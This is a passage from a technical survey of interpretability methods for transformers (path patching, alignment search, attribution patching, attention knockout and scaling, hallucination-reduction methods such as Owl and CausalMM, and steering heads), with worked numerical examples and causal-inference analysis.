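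Some internal interventions, such as zero ablation, do not edit the input. *Weight Patching* (2026) also gives a base model and a specialised version of it the same input, then copies activations from the specialised model into the base model. The result therefore depends on which two models the researcher compares.

### Patching one path

Ordinary patching changes a component for everything downstream. Path patching restricts the change to the connection between a sender and a receiver. Suppose a sender A affects a receiver C directly and also through a head B, with

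B = 2A and C = A + B.

In the clean run A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3. In the corrupted run all three are 0. Noising A lowers C from 3 to 0, but this doesn't show how much of the drop came through B. If the researcher noises A but holds B at its clean value of 2, C falls only to 2, so the direct path from A to C accounts for 1 of the 3 points.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) uses path patching to work out how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The researcher runs the model on the original sentence with the sender's activation taken from another sentence and every other attention head held at its original value. The researcher then saves the receiver's resulting value and inserts only that value into a final run on the original sentence. The feed-forward blocks are not held fixed, so a "direct" path may still pass through them. *Localizing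 Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later generalized the technique into a way to state and test claims about which paths matter.

Zhang and Nanda's results suggest why the extra work is worthwhile. When they patched whole heads on this task, they detected at most one of the three heads that copy the name into the answer.

### Patching a direction

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and a single concept may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for a direction in the space of activations and patches only that. With h as the activation in the run that the researcher wants to change and h′ as the activation from the other input, the new activation is

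h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rh + DRh′].

R is a learned rotation that expresses the activation in new coordinates. D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to be swapped and a 0 for the others, and I is the identity matrix. R⁻¹ rotates the result back.

The adding machine from earlier shows why this can be necessary. Let s be the sum of the first two numbers and t the third number, and suppose the network stores them in two neurons as

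n1 = t + s and n2 = t − s,

with n1 as the output. The input [1, 3, 5] gives (9, 1) and [4, 5, 6] gives (15, −3). Copying s from the second run into the first should give 14, as before. But copying n1 gives 15, and copying n2 leaves the output at 9. The researcher has to recover s = (n1 − n2)/2 and t = (n1 + n2)/2, swap s alone, and convert back. The neurons become (14, −4) and the output is 14. Apart from a scaling factor, this conversion is a rotation by 45 degrees.

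In a real network, nobody knows the rotation in advance. The researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "add the first two numbers, then the third", and calculates what the output should be after each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts R to make the network's outputs match these predictions as often as possible. Researchers call the degree of match interchange intervention accuracy. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable means that every intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and the network.

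The original study reached a perfect match on two tasks: deciding whether objects are equal and deciding whether one word implies another. But the representation for the second task could be broken down into the identities of the words, so the match did not settle what the network was representing.

Early versions also required the researcher to choose how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, replaces this choice with a learned mask whose values can lie between 0 and 1, so a coordinate can take a mix of its values from the two runs.

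Mueller and colleagues warn that the search requires a hypothesis and suitable pairs of inputs, and that the learned rotation could pick up a concept the model does not use. If the match is poor, the score does not show which part of the hypothesis was wrong.

### Estimating a patch from the gradient

Testing every component separately takes one run per component and input pair. Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by using the gradient, the slope of the output measure M with respect to each activation. If the activation is a and its replacement is a′, the estimated effect is

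∇M(a) · (a′ − a).

One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every activation. The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly as the activation goes from a to a′.

The gradient estimate can be badly wrong when a patch changes the input to a softmax. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first has a logit 5 higher than the second. The first token's attention weight is about 0.993. If a patch lowers its logit by 10, to 5 below the other, the weight falls to 0.007, a drop of 0.987. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0066, so the estimated drop is 0.066. *AtP* (2024) corrects this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only from there on. It also corrects for positive and negative effects that cancel in the gradient.

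Estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares the estimated and exact effects of patching connections between components. The estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects and explained only 27% of the variation in them.

More recent methods try to correct the errors without losing speed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a term for the curvature of the output, which takes one more calculation of a similar kind. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that four components of GPT-2 caused 80% of the error in its test, and measures a few components exactly instead of estimating them. When errors are that concentrated, it makes sense to screen a large model with gradients and check the results with exact patches, since a low estimate alone is weak evidence that a component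 doesn't matter.

### Which components do researchers intervene on?

Mueller and colleagues organise their survey by the unit researchers change. A model has few layers, so they are easy to test, but each carries so much information that patching one rarely reveals how the model works. Neurons and attention heads are smaller, and researchers can still list them and test them one by one. Testing combinations is much harder. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 2^144 possible sets, so Vig and colleagues added heads one at a time, choosing the most useful each time.

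Directions that combine many neurons are often easier to interpret than single neurons. There are infinitely many of them, so researchers have to find them through training, for example with distributed alignment search or a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation from a small number of directions, without anyone naming the concepts beforehand. Its reconstruction is imperfect, so the model may not rely on a direction that people can understand.

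Mueller and colleagues recommend starting with sparse autoencoders when explaining a behaviour without a prior hypothesis, and using alignment search when testing a specific one. They consider layers, heads or neurons sufficient if the aim is only to locate a behaviour or edit the model. But they cite Hase and colleagues, who found that the best place to edit a fact is not always where patching locates it.

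The evidence on sparse-autoencoder directions is mixed. Mueller and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues reduced bias more effectively by removing these directions than by removing neurons. But Wu and colleagues found that directions learned from labelled examples worked much better than sparse-autoencoder directions for steering a model.

Attention heads are practical to intervene on when studying how information moves between tokens. Patching a head's output replaces the combined result of its attention weights and value vectors, so researchers have to change the weights separately to test whether they matter.

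## How is attention adjusted by degrees?

Researchers change attention weights during a run to test their effect separately from that of value vectors. They can block attention between two tokens completely, or shift increasing amounts of attention from the text to the image and measure how the output changes.

### Do attention weights explain an output?

Researchers can draw attention weights as a map of the words a model relies on. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that if these weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test whether different weights would change the prediction, they kept the rest of the network fixed and looked for other weights that gave the same output. In one example, the new weights fell on entirely different words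 and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Their conclusion applied mainly to recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that on some datasets a model did just as well with frozen attention weights as with learned ones. If the weights can change freely on a task that doesn't need attention, that is weak evidence that they can on tasks that do. They proposed a stricter test, which trains a whole model to have different attention and checks whether it can still make the same predictions.

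Moving attention weight between two positions with the same value does not change the output. If both values are 3, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 3, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Positions can hold similar values when earlier layers have already mixed information between them.

Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and conclude that attention maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which an intervention then has to test. They describe this as a move from observing to intervening. But Jain and Wallace had already intervened on the attention weights, so the two sides also disagreed about which interventions are informative.

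An unchanged output is informative only if the intervention moved the attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) studies GPT-2 and other models that write text one token at a time. It first confirms that the intervention has moved 16% to 24% of the attention, then tests whether behaviour changes as predicted.

### Removing a link

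Attention is the only route between positions, so cutting attention links can show which positions an answer draws on. Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced a method for this, called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple".

An attention knockout stops one position from attending to another by setting the attention logit between them to minus infinity. The exponential of that logit is zero, so the attention weight becomes zero, and softmax spreads the lost share over the other positions, strengthening every remaining link. For example, if a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, cutting the first link changes the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

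Geva and colleagues cut attention links to the last position in all heads, across a window of 9 of the 48 layers in their version of GPT-2 and 5 of the 28 layers in GPT-J. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation ("is owned by") before the subject. A knockout tests only the direct route, since information about the subject can still reach the last position through the words in between.

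*Map the Flow* (2025) applies the same method to models that answer questions about videos. It blocks links between frames, or from the video to the question, and reports the percentage change in the probability of the model's original answer.

Because a knockout disturbs the whole computation, a drop in performance may have little to do with the link that was cut. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore compares each knockout with others that cut different kinds of link in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses a more specific control. It tests heads that seem to connect a cultural item with an identity by stopping the identity's tokens from attending to the item. The control makes the same cut for an identity that has no association with the item. If the heads connect items with their associated identities, only the first cut should weaken the measured effect.

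Researchers can also weaken one link without strengthening all the others by swapping two attention weights after softmax, so that 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) compared this with a knockout in two object detectors, whose candidate detections exchange information through attention. The knockout changed the edited candidate's own quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.081 more than the swap did in one detector and by 0.035 more in the other. They paired each knockout with the swap closest to it in size, but the sizes were not equal, so some of the difference may reflect a stronger intervention rather than a different kind.

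### Adding a bias or scaling the weights

For a smaller adjustment, a researcher can add a number b, called a bias, to the logits of some tokens. This multiplies their exponentials by e^b before softmax divides by the total. If the tokens held a share s of the attention, their new share is

s·e^b / (s·e^b + 1 − s).

Suppose a head gives the image tokens 0.20 of its attention and the text tokens 0.80. Adding a bias of 1 to the image logits multiplies 0.20 by 2.72 to give 0.54, so the new image share is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.80), or about 0.40. A researcher can instead scale the attention weights after softmax, for example by 1.4 for the image and 0.5 for the text.

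| Change | Image | Text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add 1 to the image logits | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Add 2 to the image logits | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Multiply the weights by 1.4 and 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Multiply, then renormalise | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Scaling without renormalising leaves the attention weights summing to 0.68. The head then usually adds a smaller vector to the residual stream, so any effect on the output combines the shift in attention towards the picture with the head's smaller contribution. Renormalising (dividing by the total) removes the second change. Only the ratio of the two factors then matters, so factors of 1.4 and 0.5 have the same effect as a bias of about 1.03.

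Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, use a rule that lies between the two. They raise each image logit z by a fraction of its own size,

z_new = z + α·|z|,

and then apply softmax. For LLaVA, α is 0.5. They do not select particular heads, because they expect heads that pay little attention to the picture to receive a smaller change. The rule does not guarantee this. It raises a logit of −4 by 2, exactly as much as a logit of 4.

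The rule can also change two identical attention patterns by different amounts. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an image token and a text token get weights of 0.20 and 0.80 whether their logits are 0 and 1.39 or 4 and 5.39. With α = 0.5, an image logit of 0 stays at 0 and its weight stays at 0.20, while an image logit of 4 rises to 6 and its weight rises to 0.65. A reader therefore can't work out from α alone how much attention moved.

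### Where a head looks and what it finds there

All of these operations change a head's attention weights. A researcher can also keep the weights and replace a value vector, which changes the information a token contributes to the head's output. Kim and colleagues did this inside a vision encoder by giving image tokens that received little attention the image's average value.

The two kinds of change can give opposite results at an attention sink, a position that draws a large share of attention from many other positions. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that sinks can serve two different functions that look the same on an attention map. Softmax forces a head to distribute all its attention, even when it has nothing useful to add. Some sinks have a value vector close to zero, so a head can attend to them and add almost nothing. Others have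 a value vector of ordinary size, and heads use them to add much the same vector at every position.

Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of 0.9 and another token a weight of 0.1, and their values are 0 and 10, so the head's output is 1. Setting the sink's value to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero. Knocking out the link to the sink raises the other token's weight to 1 and the output to 10. A researcher who tried only the knockout might conclude that the sink held important information, when it was keeping the head's output small by taking most of the attention weight.

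Fesser and colleagues found this pattern in trained vision transformers. For sinks with near-zero values, setting the value to zero had little effect on the final representation of the image, but removing attention to the sink had a much larger effect. For sinks that add a shared vector, both changes had a large effect. Replacing such a sink's value with the one from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's value, which suggests that the shared vector contains little information about the particular image.

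### How Owl moves attention towards the picture

Yu and colleagues' method for reducing object hallucination, which they call Owl, adjusts attention to the picture and the text separately. It starts from a causal graph with four paths:

X_V → A_V → Y and P_V → A_V → Y

X_T → A_T → Y and P_T → A_T → Y

In Yu and colleagues' causal graph, X_V is the picture, X_T is the text, A_V and A_T are the attention to each, and Y is the output. P_V and P_T are priors, tendencies the model learned in training, such as expecting a frisbee on a lawn. Nobody can set the priors directly, so Yu and colleagues set the attention instead, which they write as do(A_V = A*_V) and do(A_T = A*_T). They say this isolates the effect of attention from upstream biases, but that depends on the graph being right.

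Owl decides when to intervene by calculating a ratio for each layer as the model generates each token. The ratio is the average attention weight per image token divided by the average per text token, including the caption so far. Because it uses averages, the ratio also depends on the number of tokens. LLaVA uses 576 image tokens. If they share 0.20 of the attention and 100 text tokens share 0.80, the ratio is about 0.043. With 200 text tokens and the same shares, it is about 0.087. A longer caption can therefore make the model look better grounded in the image even when the split of attention between image and text hasn't changed.

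Yu and colleagues set the threshold for each layer using 2,000 examples of hallucination. They measured the ratio at the invented words and, by default, chose the threshold so that 80% of those words fall below it. This does not show how many correct words also fall below it, and there may be many, since *HaloProbe* found that invented objects often get as much attention as real ones at the same position in a caption.

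When the ratio V is below the threshold V_b, Owl adds a correction to its two scaling coefficients, α for the image and β for the text. The published equation for the correction is

T·(V − V_b) / V_b,

with a maximum of T, which is set to 0.2. According to the text, the coefficients increase when V is below V_b, but the equation gives a negative number in that case. If V is half of V_b, the correction is −0.1. For LLaVA, this would lower α from 0.4 to 0.3 and β from 0.5 to 0.4, which weakens the intervention where the model is supposed to need it most. Replacing V − V_b with V_b − V would raise them to 0.5 and 0.6, as the text describes, so the printed sign is probably a mistake.

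Owl then runs the model along two paths. The visual path changes each image weight from A to A + α|A| and each text weight to A − β|A|. The text path reverses the signs to imitate a model that relies too heavily on text. Yu and colleagues do not say whether this happens before or after softmax. They call A an attention weight, which suggests after softmax. But weights are never negative after softmax, so the absolute-value signs would serve no purpose, and Liu and colleagues use the same form before softmax.

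The strength of the intervention depends on whether Owl scales attention before or after softmax. If it scales after softmax and then renormalises, LLaVA's basic coefficients on the visual path are the factors of 1.4 and 0.5 in the example above, which raise the image share from 0.20 to 0.41. On the text path, factors of 0.6 and 1.5 lower the share from 0.20 to 0.09. If Owl scales before softmax, the same coefficients can change the shares by very different amounts, depending on each head's logits.

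Finally, Owl combines the probabilities from the two paths:

softmax[(1 + λ)·log p_visual − λ·log p_text],

with λ = 0.2. Suppose the visual path gives "grass" and "frisbee" a probability of 0.30 each, while the text path gives "grass" 0.10 and "frisbee" 0.60. The visual path alone has no preference, but after the subtraction "grass" is 6^0.2, or about 1.4, times as likely as "frisbee". An improvement from the complete method can therefore come from the extra attention to the picture, from the subtraction, or from both.

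Yu and colleagues measure the effect of changing attention to one source at a time by comparing captions before and after the change. Their formula gives +1 if a caption's hallucination score falls and −1 otherwise, then averages the results. A caption with no invented objects can't improve, so it counts as −1. An adjustment that does nothing therefore scores −1, although most people would expect zero.

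### Comparing the output with scrambled attention

CausalMM, an earlier method, disrupts attention instead of steering it. In *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025) replace the attention in the vision encoder, the language decoder or both with one of several substitutes. Random attention uses randomly drawn values, and uniform attention gives every token nearly the same value. Reversed attention subtracts each value from the largest, so 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0, 0.2 and 0.3. In the vision encoder, they also shuffle the values between locations.

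Random attention does not depend on the picture or the prompt, as in a hard intervention. Reversed and shuffled attention still depend on the original pattern, so they are soft interventions, although they can change the weights far more than Owl does.

CausalMM then compares each token's ordinary score ℓ with its score under the substitute attention, ℓ_cf, and uses

ℓ + γ·(ℓ − ℓ_cf).

Suppose "grass" scores 2.0 normally and 1.0 with scrambled attention, while "frisbee" scores 2.1 and 2.0. With γ = 1, "grass" ends at 3.0 and "frisbee" at 2.2. The method favours words whose scores fall when attention is scrambled, on the assumption that the others come from the model's priors.

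Owl and CausalMM both subtract the output of a run with worse attention. Liu and colleagues subtract the output of a run without the picture. They had found that LLaVA often wrote the same invented object from the caption so far, without the picture. Their method combines an internal intervention, which scales attention, with an input perturbation, which estimates what the text alone would produce.

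The causal graph behind CausalMM also differs from Owl's. Zhou and colleagues let the image tokens, text tokens and language prior affect the output directly as well as through attention, while Owl's graph has no direct arrows from these to the output.

### Does a stronger bias have a larger effect?

If attention to part of a picture controls what a model describes, then moving more attention there should have a larger effect, at least up to a point. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, using comic strips with six panels in a row. They asked the model about each panel in turn and scored each attention head by its average attention to the panel in question. They called the 100 highest-scoring of the model's 1,152 heads "gaze heads".

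They then asked the model a general question about the strip and tried to make it describe a panel they chose. In the gaze heads, they added a bias to the attention logits of that panel's tokens and subtracted the same amount from the logits of the other panels' tokens. Another language model judged which panel the answer described. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Bias | Gaze heads | Random other heads |
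|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 13.8% |
| 100 | 79.8% | 15.2% |
| 1,000 | 76.8% | 13.5% |
| 10,000 | 83.1% | 14.6% |

The random heads did worse than guessing because incoherent or nearly unchanged answers counted as failures. The large gap between the columns is good evidence that these heads can control what the model describes.

The five rows provide less evidence about the effect of bias size than they appear to. A bias of 10 multiplies the exponentiated attention score by about 22,000, so a head that gave a panel 1% of its attention would give it more than 99%, although Gandikota and Bau describe this bias as far softer than 10,000. The sweep therefore compares one moderate bias with four that are nearly total, and most of the change happens somewhere between 1 and 10.

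Success also depends on how many heads are steered. It was 36% with 5 gaze heads, 83.1% with 100 and 73.0% with 200. Applying the bias to every head destroyed the output, and success fell to 0.9%. Owl's scaling is milder, but Yu and colleagues found that large values of α still removed correct content from the captions.

Gaze heads also work outside comics. On ordinary photographs, directing them to one object made the model name it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads.

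### Where does the extra attention come from?

Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, used the same kind of bias on three audio models. Each recording had six people speaking in turn, and the models described the requested speaker 6% to 16% of the time. With a bias on 100 heads, they described whichever speaker Das chose 90.7% to 99.0% of the time. Das checked in every run that the attention had changed, because another team had found that a similar bias never reached one part of their model.

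Das measured where the chosen speaker's extra attention came from in one of the models, Ultravox. At a bias of 2, 82% of it came from the other five speakers. At a bias of 5, only 17% did, while 42% came from the written prompt and 41% from the attention sink at the start of the sequence. Steering success levelled off at this bias, at 98.7%. Raising the bias to 10,000 increased the sink's share to 56% but barely changed steering success, which was 99.0%.

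This follows from the way softmax divides attention. Suppose a head gives the chosen speaker 0.02 of its attention, the other speakers 0.10 in total, and the prompt and sink the remaining 0.88. A bias of 2 raises the chosen speaker's share to 0.14, and 71% of the gain comes from the other speakers. A bias of 5 raises it to 0.77. Only 13% of that gain comes from the other speakers, because their combined share was only 0.10 to begin with, and the rest comes from the prompt and sink.

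Taking attention from a sink may also have its own effect. If the sink in Ultravox has a near-zero value vector, like some that Fesser and colleagues studied in vision transformers, these heads were adding little before the intervention. The bias would then both direct their attention to the chosen speaker and increase the size of their output. Das suggests changing only the attention to the sink to see how much of the steering remains, but has not run that test.

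Das also found that steering success can vary widely between sets of random control heads. Five random sets of 29 heads in Ultravox, matched to the chosen set by number of heads per layer, steered successfully between 0.8% and 65.0% of the time. In another model, Qwen2-Audio, five sets of 34 heads ranged only from 13.3% to 15.8%. Comparison with a single random set can therefore make the chosen heads look much more distinctive than they are, or not distinctive at all. The main steering results are more reliable because the chosen 100 heads in Ultravox succeeded 99.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the best of ten random sets.

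Steering success also depends on how researchers choose heads. A head can score highly on Gandikota and Bau's measure because it attends strongly to all the audio, whichever speaker the question is about. Das instead ranked heads by the fraction of their audio attention that went to the right speaker. In Ultravox, the two rankings shared only 4 of their top 100 heads. Steering succeeded 1.7% of the time with heads from Gandikota and Bau's ranking and 99.0% of the time with heads from Das's. The heads from Gandikota and Bau's ranking were also in much earlier layers, so depth may explain part of the difference.

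A failure to steer doesn't prove that a model lacks such heads. Gandikota and Bau succeeded only 8.3% of the time with Bunny, a smaller vision-language model, and suggested that its separately trained vision encoder might be the reason. Das used the same comics and the same way of ranking heads, and succeeded 38.3% of the time with the panels in a row. When Das cropped the row to its central square, which removed four of the six panels, success fell to 15.8%. Cropping could therefore explain the low success rate in the original test, but nobody has shown that the pictures in that test were cropped this way.

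## Does adjusting attention remove the influence of biased inputs?

Scaling attention can improve a model's captions. Yu and colleagues also argue that Owl, by setting attention, separates attention's effect from biases further upstream. If so, researchers could block a model's tendency to add frisbees to captions of lawns without finding where in the weights that tendency lies.

### The argument for isolation

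Researchers can't switch off a trained model's expectation that lawns come with frisbees, because no single number in the model represents it. But if this expectation affects the caption only by drawing attention away from the picture, a researcher who sets the attention can stop the expectation from influencing the caption. The same reasoning applies to a misleading prompt. Yu and colleagues make this assumption when they write that priors influence the output "exclusively through" attention.

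The argument is valid if its premise is true, and medical trials use part of the same logic. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, give the example of a treatment whose relationship with health is confounded by age. Age affects which treatment patients get and also how they fare. The joint probability of the three variables is

Pr(age) · Pr(treatment | age) · Pr(outcome | age, treatment),

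where the bar means "given". If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, only the middle term changes:

Pr(age) · Pr(treatment | coin) · Pr(outcome | age, treatment).

If everyone gets the same treatment, the middle term drops out, leaving a truncated factorisation. In the causal graph, both changes delete the arrow from age to treatment. Older patients are then no more likely than younger ones to get the treatment, so age can't create a misleading association between treatment and outcome.

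The last term stays the same, so age can still affect the outcome directly. Older patients may do worse whichever treatment they get. Owl's graph has no direct arrow from the priors to the output, so its last term would be Pr(output | attention), and fixing the attention would remove the priors' influence. The argument therefore depends on whether the priors really have no direct effect on the output.

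### A prior with two routes

A small model shows what happens if the arrow is present. Let P be 1 for photographs that trigger the prior and 0 for the others. The weights are the same in every run, so only the input can make P vary. Let A be the attention to the picture, and let Y be the score of an accurate caption minus the score of one with a frisbee. Suppose that

A = 0.6 − 0.4P and Y = 2A − P.

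The prior lowers attention from 0.6 to 0.2, which lowers Y by 0.8. The prior also lowers Y by 1 through a route that bypasses attention.

Someone who only observes this model sees that Y is 1.2 when attention is 0.6, and −0.6 when attention is 0.2. The slope between these points is 1.8 / 0.4 = 4.5, but the true effect of attention is 2. The observed slope is too steep because it also includes the prior's effect on Y that does not pass through attention.

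| Intervention | Y when P = 0 | Y when P = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | −0.60 | 1.80 |
| Set A to 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiply A by 1.4 | 1.68 | −0.44 | 2.12 |
| Add 0.1 to A | 1.40 | −0.40 | 1.80 |

Setting A to 0.5 is a hard intervention. It removes the part of the gap that passes through attention and leaves the 1.0 that bypasses attention. Any other constant would leave the same gap.

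Multiplying A by 1.4 is a soft intervention, and it recovers the true slope of 2. When P is 0, A rises by 0.24 and Y by 0.48. When P is 1, A rises by 0.08 and Y by 0.16. Every photograph gets a better score, but the prior makes a bigger difference than before. The gap in Y between P = 0 and P = 1 widens to 2.12 because scaling adds the most attention where there was already the most.

Adding 0.1 resembles an example from Eberhardt and Scheines, in which researchers study income and health by giving each person an extra $10,000 a year. Income still depends on social background, which also affects health. Eberhardt and Scheines warn that soft interventions like this one do not break correlations that come from unmeasured common causes. They also see an advantage in leaving the causal graph's arrows in place, since researchers can still detect them. If there are no unmeasured common causes,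 researchers can identify the whole graph with a single experiment that uses soft interventions on several variables at once, although it needs more data than an experiment with hard interventions.

Some soft interventions do reduce the gap. Moving A halfway to 0.6 gives attention values of 0.6 and 0.4, and the gap falls to 1.4. Owl is meant to work similarly, by intervening more strongly when attention to the picture is low. The rule A* = 1.05 − 1.25A would remove the gap completely, giving attention values of 0.3 and 0.8 and a Y of 0.6 in both cases. But the prior would still act by both routes, and the rule would only make the two effects cancel. If the bypass grew from 1 to 1.5, a gap of 0.5 would appear.

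### Measuring an effect without removing the bias

Scaling gave the right slope because each comparison used the same photograph twice. P and everything else upstream of the attention therefore had the same values in both runs, and a common cause can distort a comparison only if it differs between the cases compared.

Statisticians who study people have a harder problem. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (Díaz, 2023) illustrates it with gender and wages. Gender may affect wages through the sector a person works in, but it may also affect the person's field of study, which in turn affects both sector and wages. Data on all four variables are then not enough in general to calculate the natural direct and indirect effects. Transformers contain many variables like field of study. The residual stream entering a layer depends on the input,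 influences that layer's attention and also continues towards the output. But a researcher can run the network on one input with the attention weights from another, and so calculate effects that statisticians can't identify from data about people.

When a model writes captions, the input stays the same in both runs only until the first word changes. If scaling changes "frisbee" to "smile", the two runs continue from different text. Any difference between the finished captions is still an effect of the intervention, but some of it is indirect, because the changed words affect the words that follow. Yu and colleagues' measure of causal effect compares whole captions, so it includes this indirect effect. A researcher can exclude it by giving both runs the same text up to the word of interest.

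Removing a bias also requires that the new attention not depend on the prior and that the prior have no other route to the output. Owl does not meet the first condition because it calculates the new weights from the old ones. A hard intervention can also fail to meet it, because if a researcher copies the attention weights from a second photograph that also shows a lawn, the same prior may have shaped those weights.

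Researchers can block a prior's influence without setting the prior directly. Díaz proposes intervening on arrows instead of variables, and compares this to studies in which researchers send employers job applications that differ only in details such as the name. These studies change what employers learn about an applicant without changing the applicant. Similarly, Díaz's method sends random noise along chosen arrows and leaves the cause unchanged. In the small model, noise on the arrow from P to A leaves an average gap of 1.0, noise on the arrow from P to Y leaves 0.8, and noise on both leaves none. The method works only for arrows that the researcher knows about.

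### What can bypass attention?

Owl's graph also shows the picture affecting the output only through attention, which leaves out the value vectors. If the graph were literally correct, fixing the attention to the picture and the text would make the model write the same caption for every photograph. But attention weights only determine how much of each value vector a head passes on, so the picture can affect the output even when the weights are fixed. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, values of 2 and 4 give an output of 3, while values of 6 and 8 give 7. A prior that has shaped the value vectors can affect the output in the same way.

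For example, earlier layers might add information about frisbees to the vector of a grass patch, because grass and frisbees often appeared together in training. More attention to that patch would then make the model more likely to mention a frisbee that isn't there. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) shows a correct caption that wrongly gained a giraffe statue and a boat when Liu and colleagues' method raised attention to the picture. A single caption can't show whether the value vectors were responsible, but it shows that more attention to the picture can add errors.

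The same paper reports that low attention to the picture predicts invented objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. Its result differs from *HaloProbe*'s finding for words at the same position, perhaps because it measures attention before softmax. Either way, this relationship, like the slope of 4.5 in the small model, may include the effects of whatever else changes along with attention.

Biased inputs can also influence the output through the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks. The vector at the last position can reach the final matrix without passing through another attention head, and feed-forward blocks can add to it on the way. After the words "throwing a", a feed-forward block could raise the score for "frisbee" even if every attention weight stayed the same.

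In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models Owl was tested on. They asked the model 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, and it answered 40 correctly. They measured how far each block moved the score of the right answer relative to the wrong one by applying the model's final matrix to the residual stream before and after the block.

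| Part of the model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Feed-forward blocks, all layers | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| Feed-forward blocks, layers 16 to 22 | +8.4 | −3.5 |

Attention favoured the right answer in both groups, while the feed-forward blocks in layers 16 to 22 favoured whichever answer the model gave. Guo and colleagues conclude that these blocks are the source of the language priors that override the picture. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) describes an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, which similarly concluded that information about the picture often survives inside a model but language priors suppress it when the model answers.

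The table is weaker evidence than the size of the differences suggests. Only ten answers were wrong, and the method measures the contributions without changing them. Feed-forward blocks also process the output of attention, so if attention passed on too little information from the picture in those ten cases, the blocks might have turned a weak signal into a wrong answer.

Guo and colleagues also intervened by reducing the output of the feed-forward block in layer 18 by 60%. On the same type of question, accuracy rose only from 85.1% to 85.2% with pictures from the COCO collection, and it fell slightly with two other collections. This is less surprising given that the layer 18 block also pushed strongly towards the right answer when the model was correct, which shows that these blocks contain more than misleading priors.

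The intervention cut the share of captions with an invented object from 49.8% to 46.6%. Liu and colleagues' method, which raises attention to the picture, cut it to 35.6% in the same comparison, although the share of real objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 80.6% to 74.8%. Intervening on attention can therefore be more effective even if priors also act elsewhere. Scaling attention in the small model likewise raised every score but did not block the other route.

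Owl's graph also doesn't show that raising attention to the picture lowers attention to the text when the attention weights must sum to 1. Eberhardt and Scheines call an intervention that affects two variables together "fat-hand", and their results do not cover such interventions. Yu and colleagues raise attention to the picture, find fewer invented objects, and conclude that they have strengthened the path from the picture to the caption. The improvement could also come from the model relying less on the text.

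### Replaying and freezing attention

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a misleading prompt's effect passes through attention. They gave four open language models questions with four possible answers. In some prompts, the user first argued for one wrong answer. The models then answered wrongly in 34% to 63% of the cases they had got right without the argument.

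In cases where the argument had worked, Sun and colleagues patched one attention head at a time with its output from the prompt without the argument. In Llama 3 8B, patching a single head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 12 for the next best head. They then patched only the attention weights of the most important heads, leaving the value vectors unchanged.

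| Model and head | Attention weights only | Whole output of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1 points | 47.3 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9 points | 65.7 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27.1 points | 36.4 points |
| Qwen3 4B, head 29 | 19.9 points | 28.0 points |
| Qwen3 4B, head 31 | 28.2 points | 36.0 points |

Patching the attention weights alone produced between 71% and 89% of the effect of patching the heads' whole output. These heads mostly copy the answer option they attend to, and the argument makes them attend to a different one. Some of the remaining effect probably comes from the value vectors. Some may also come from attention to other parts of the prompt, because the patch covered only the list of answers.

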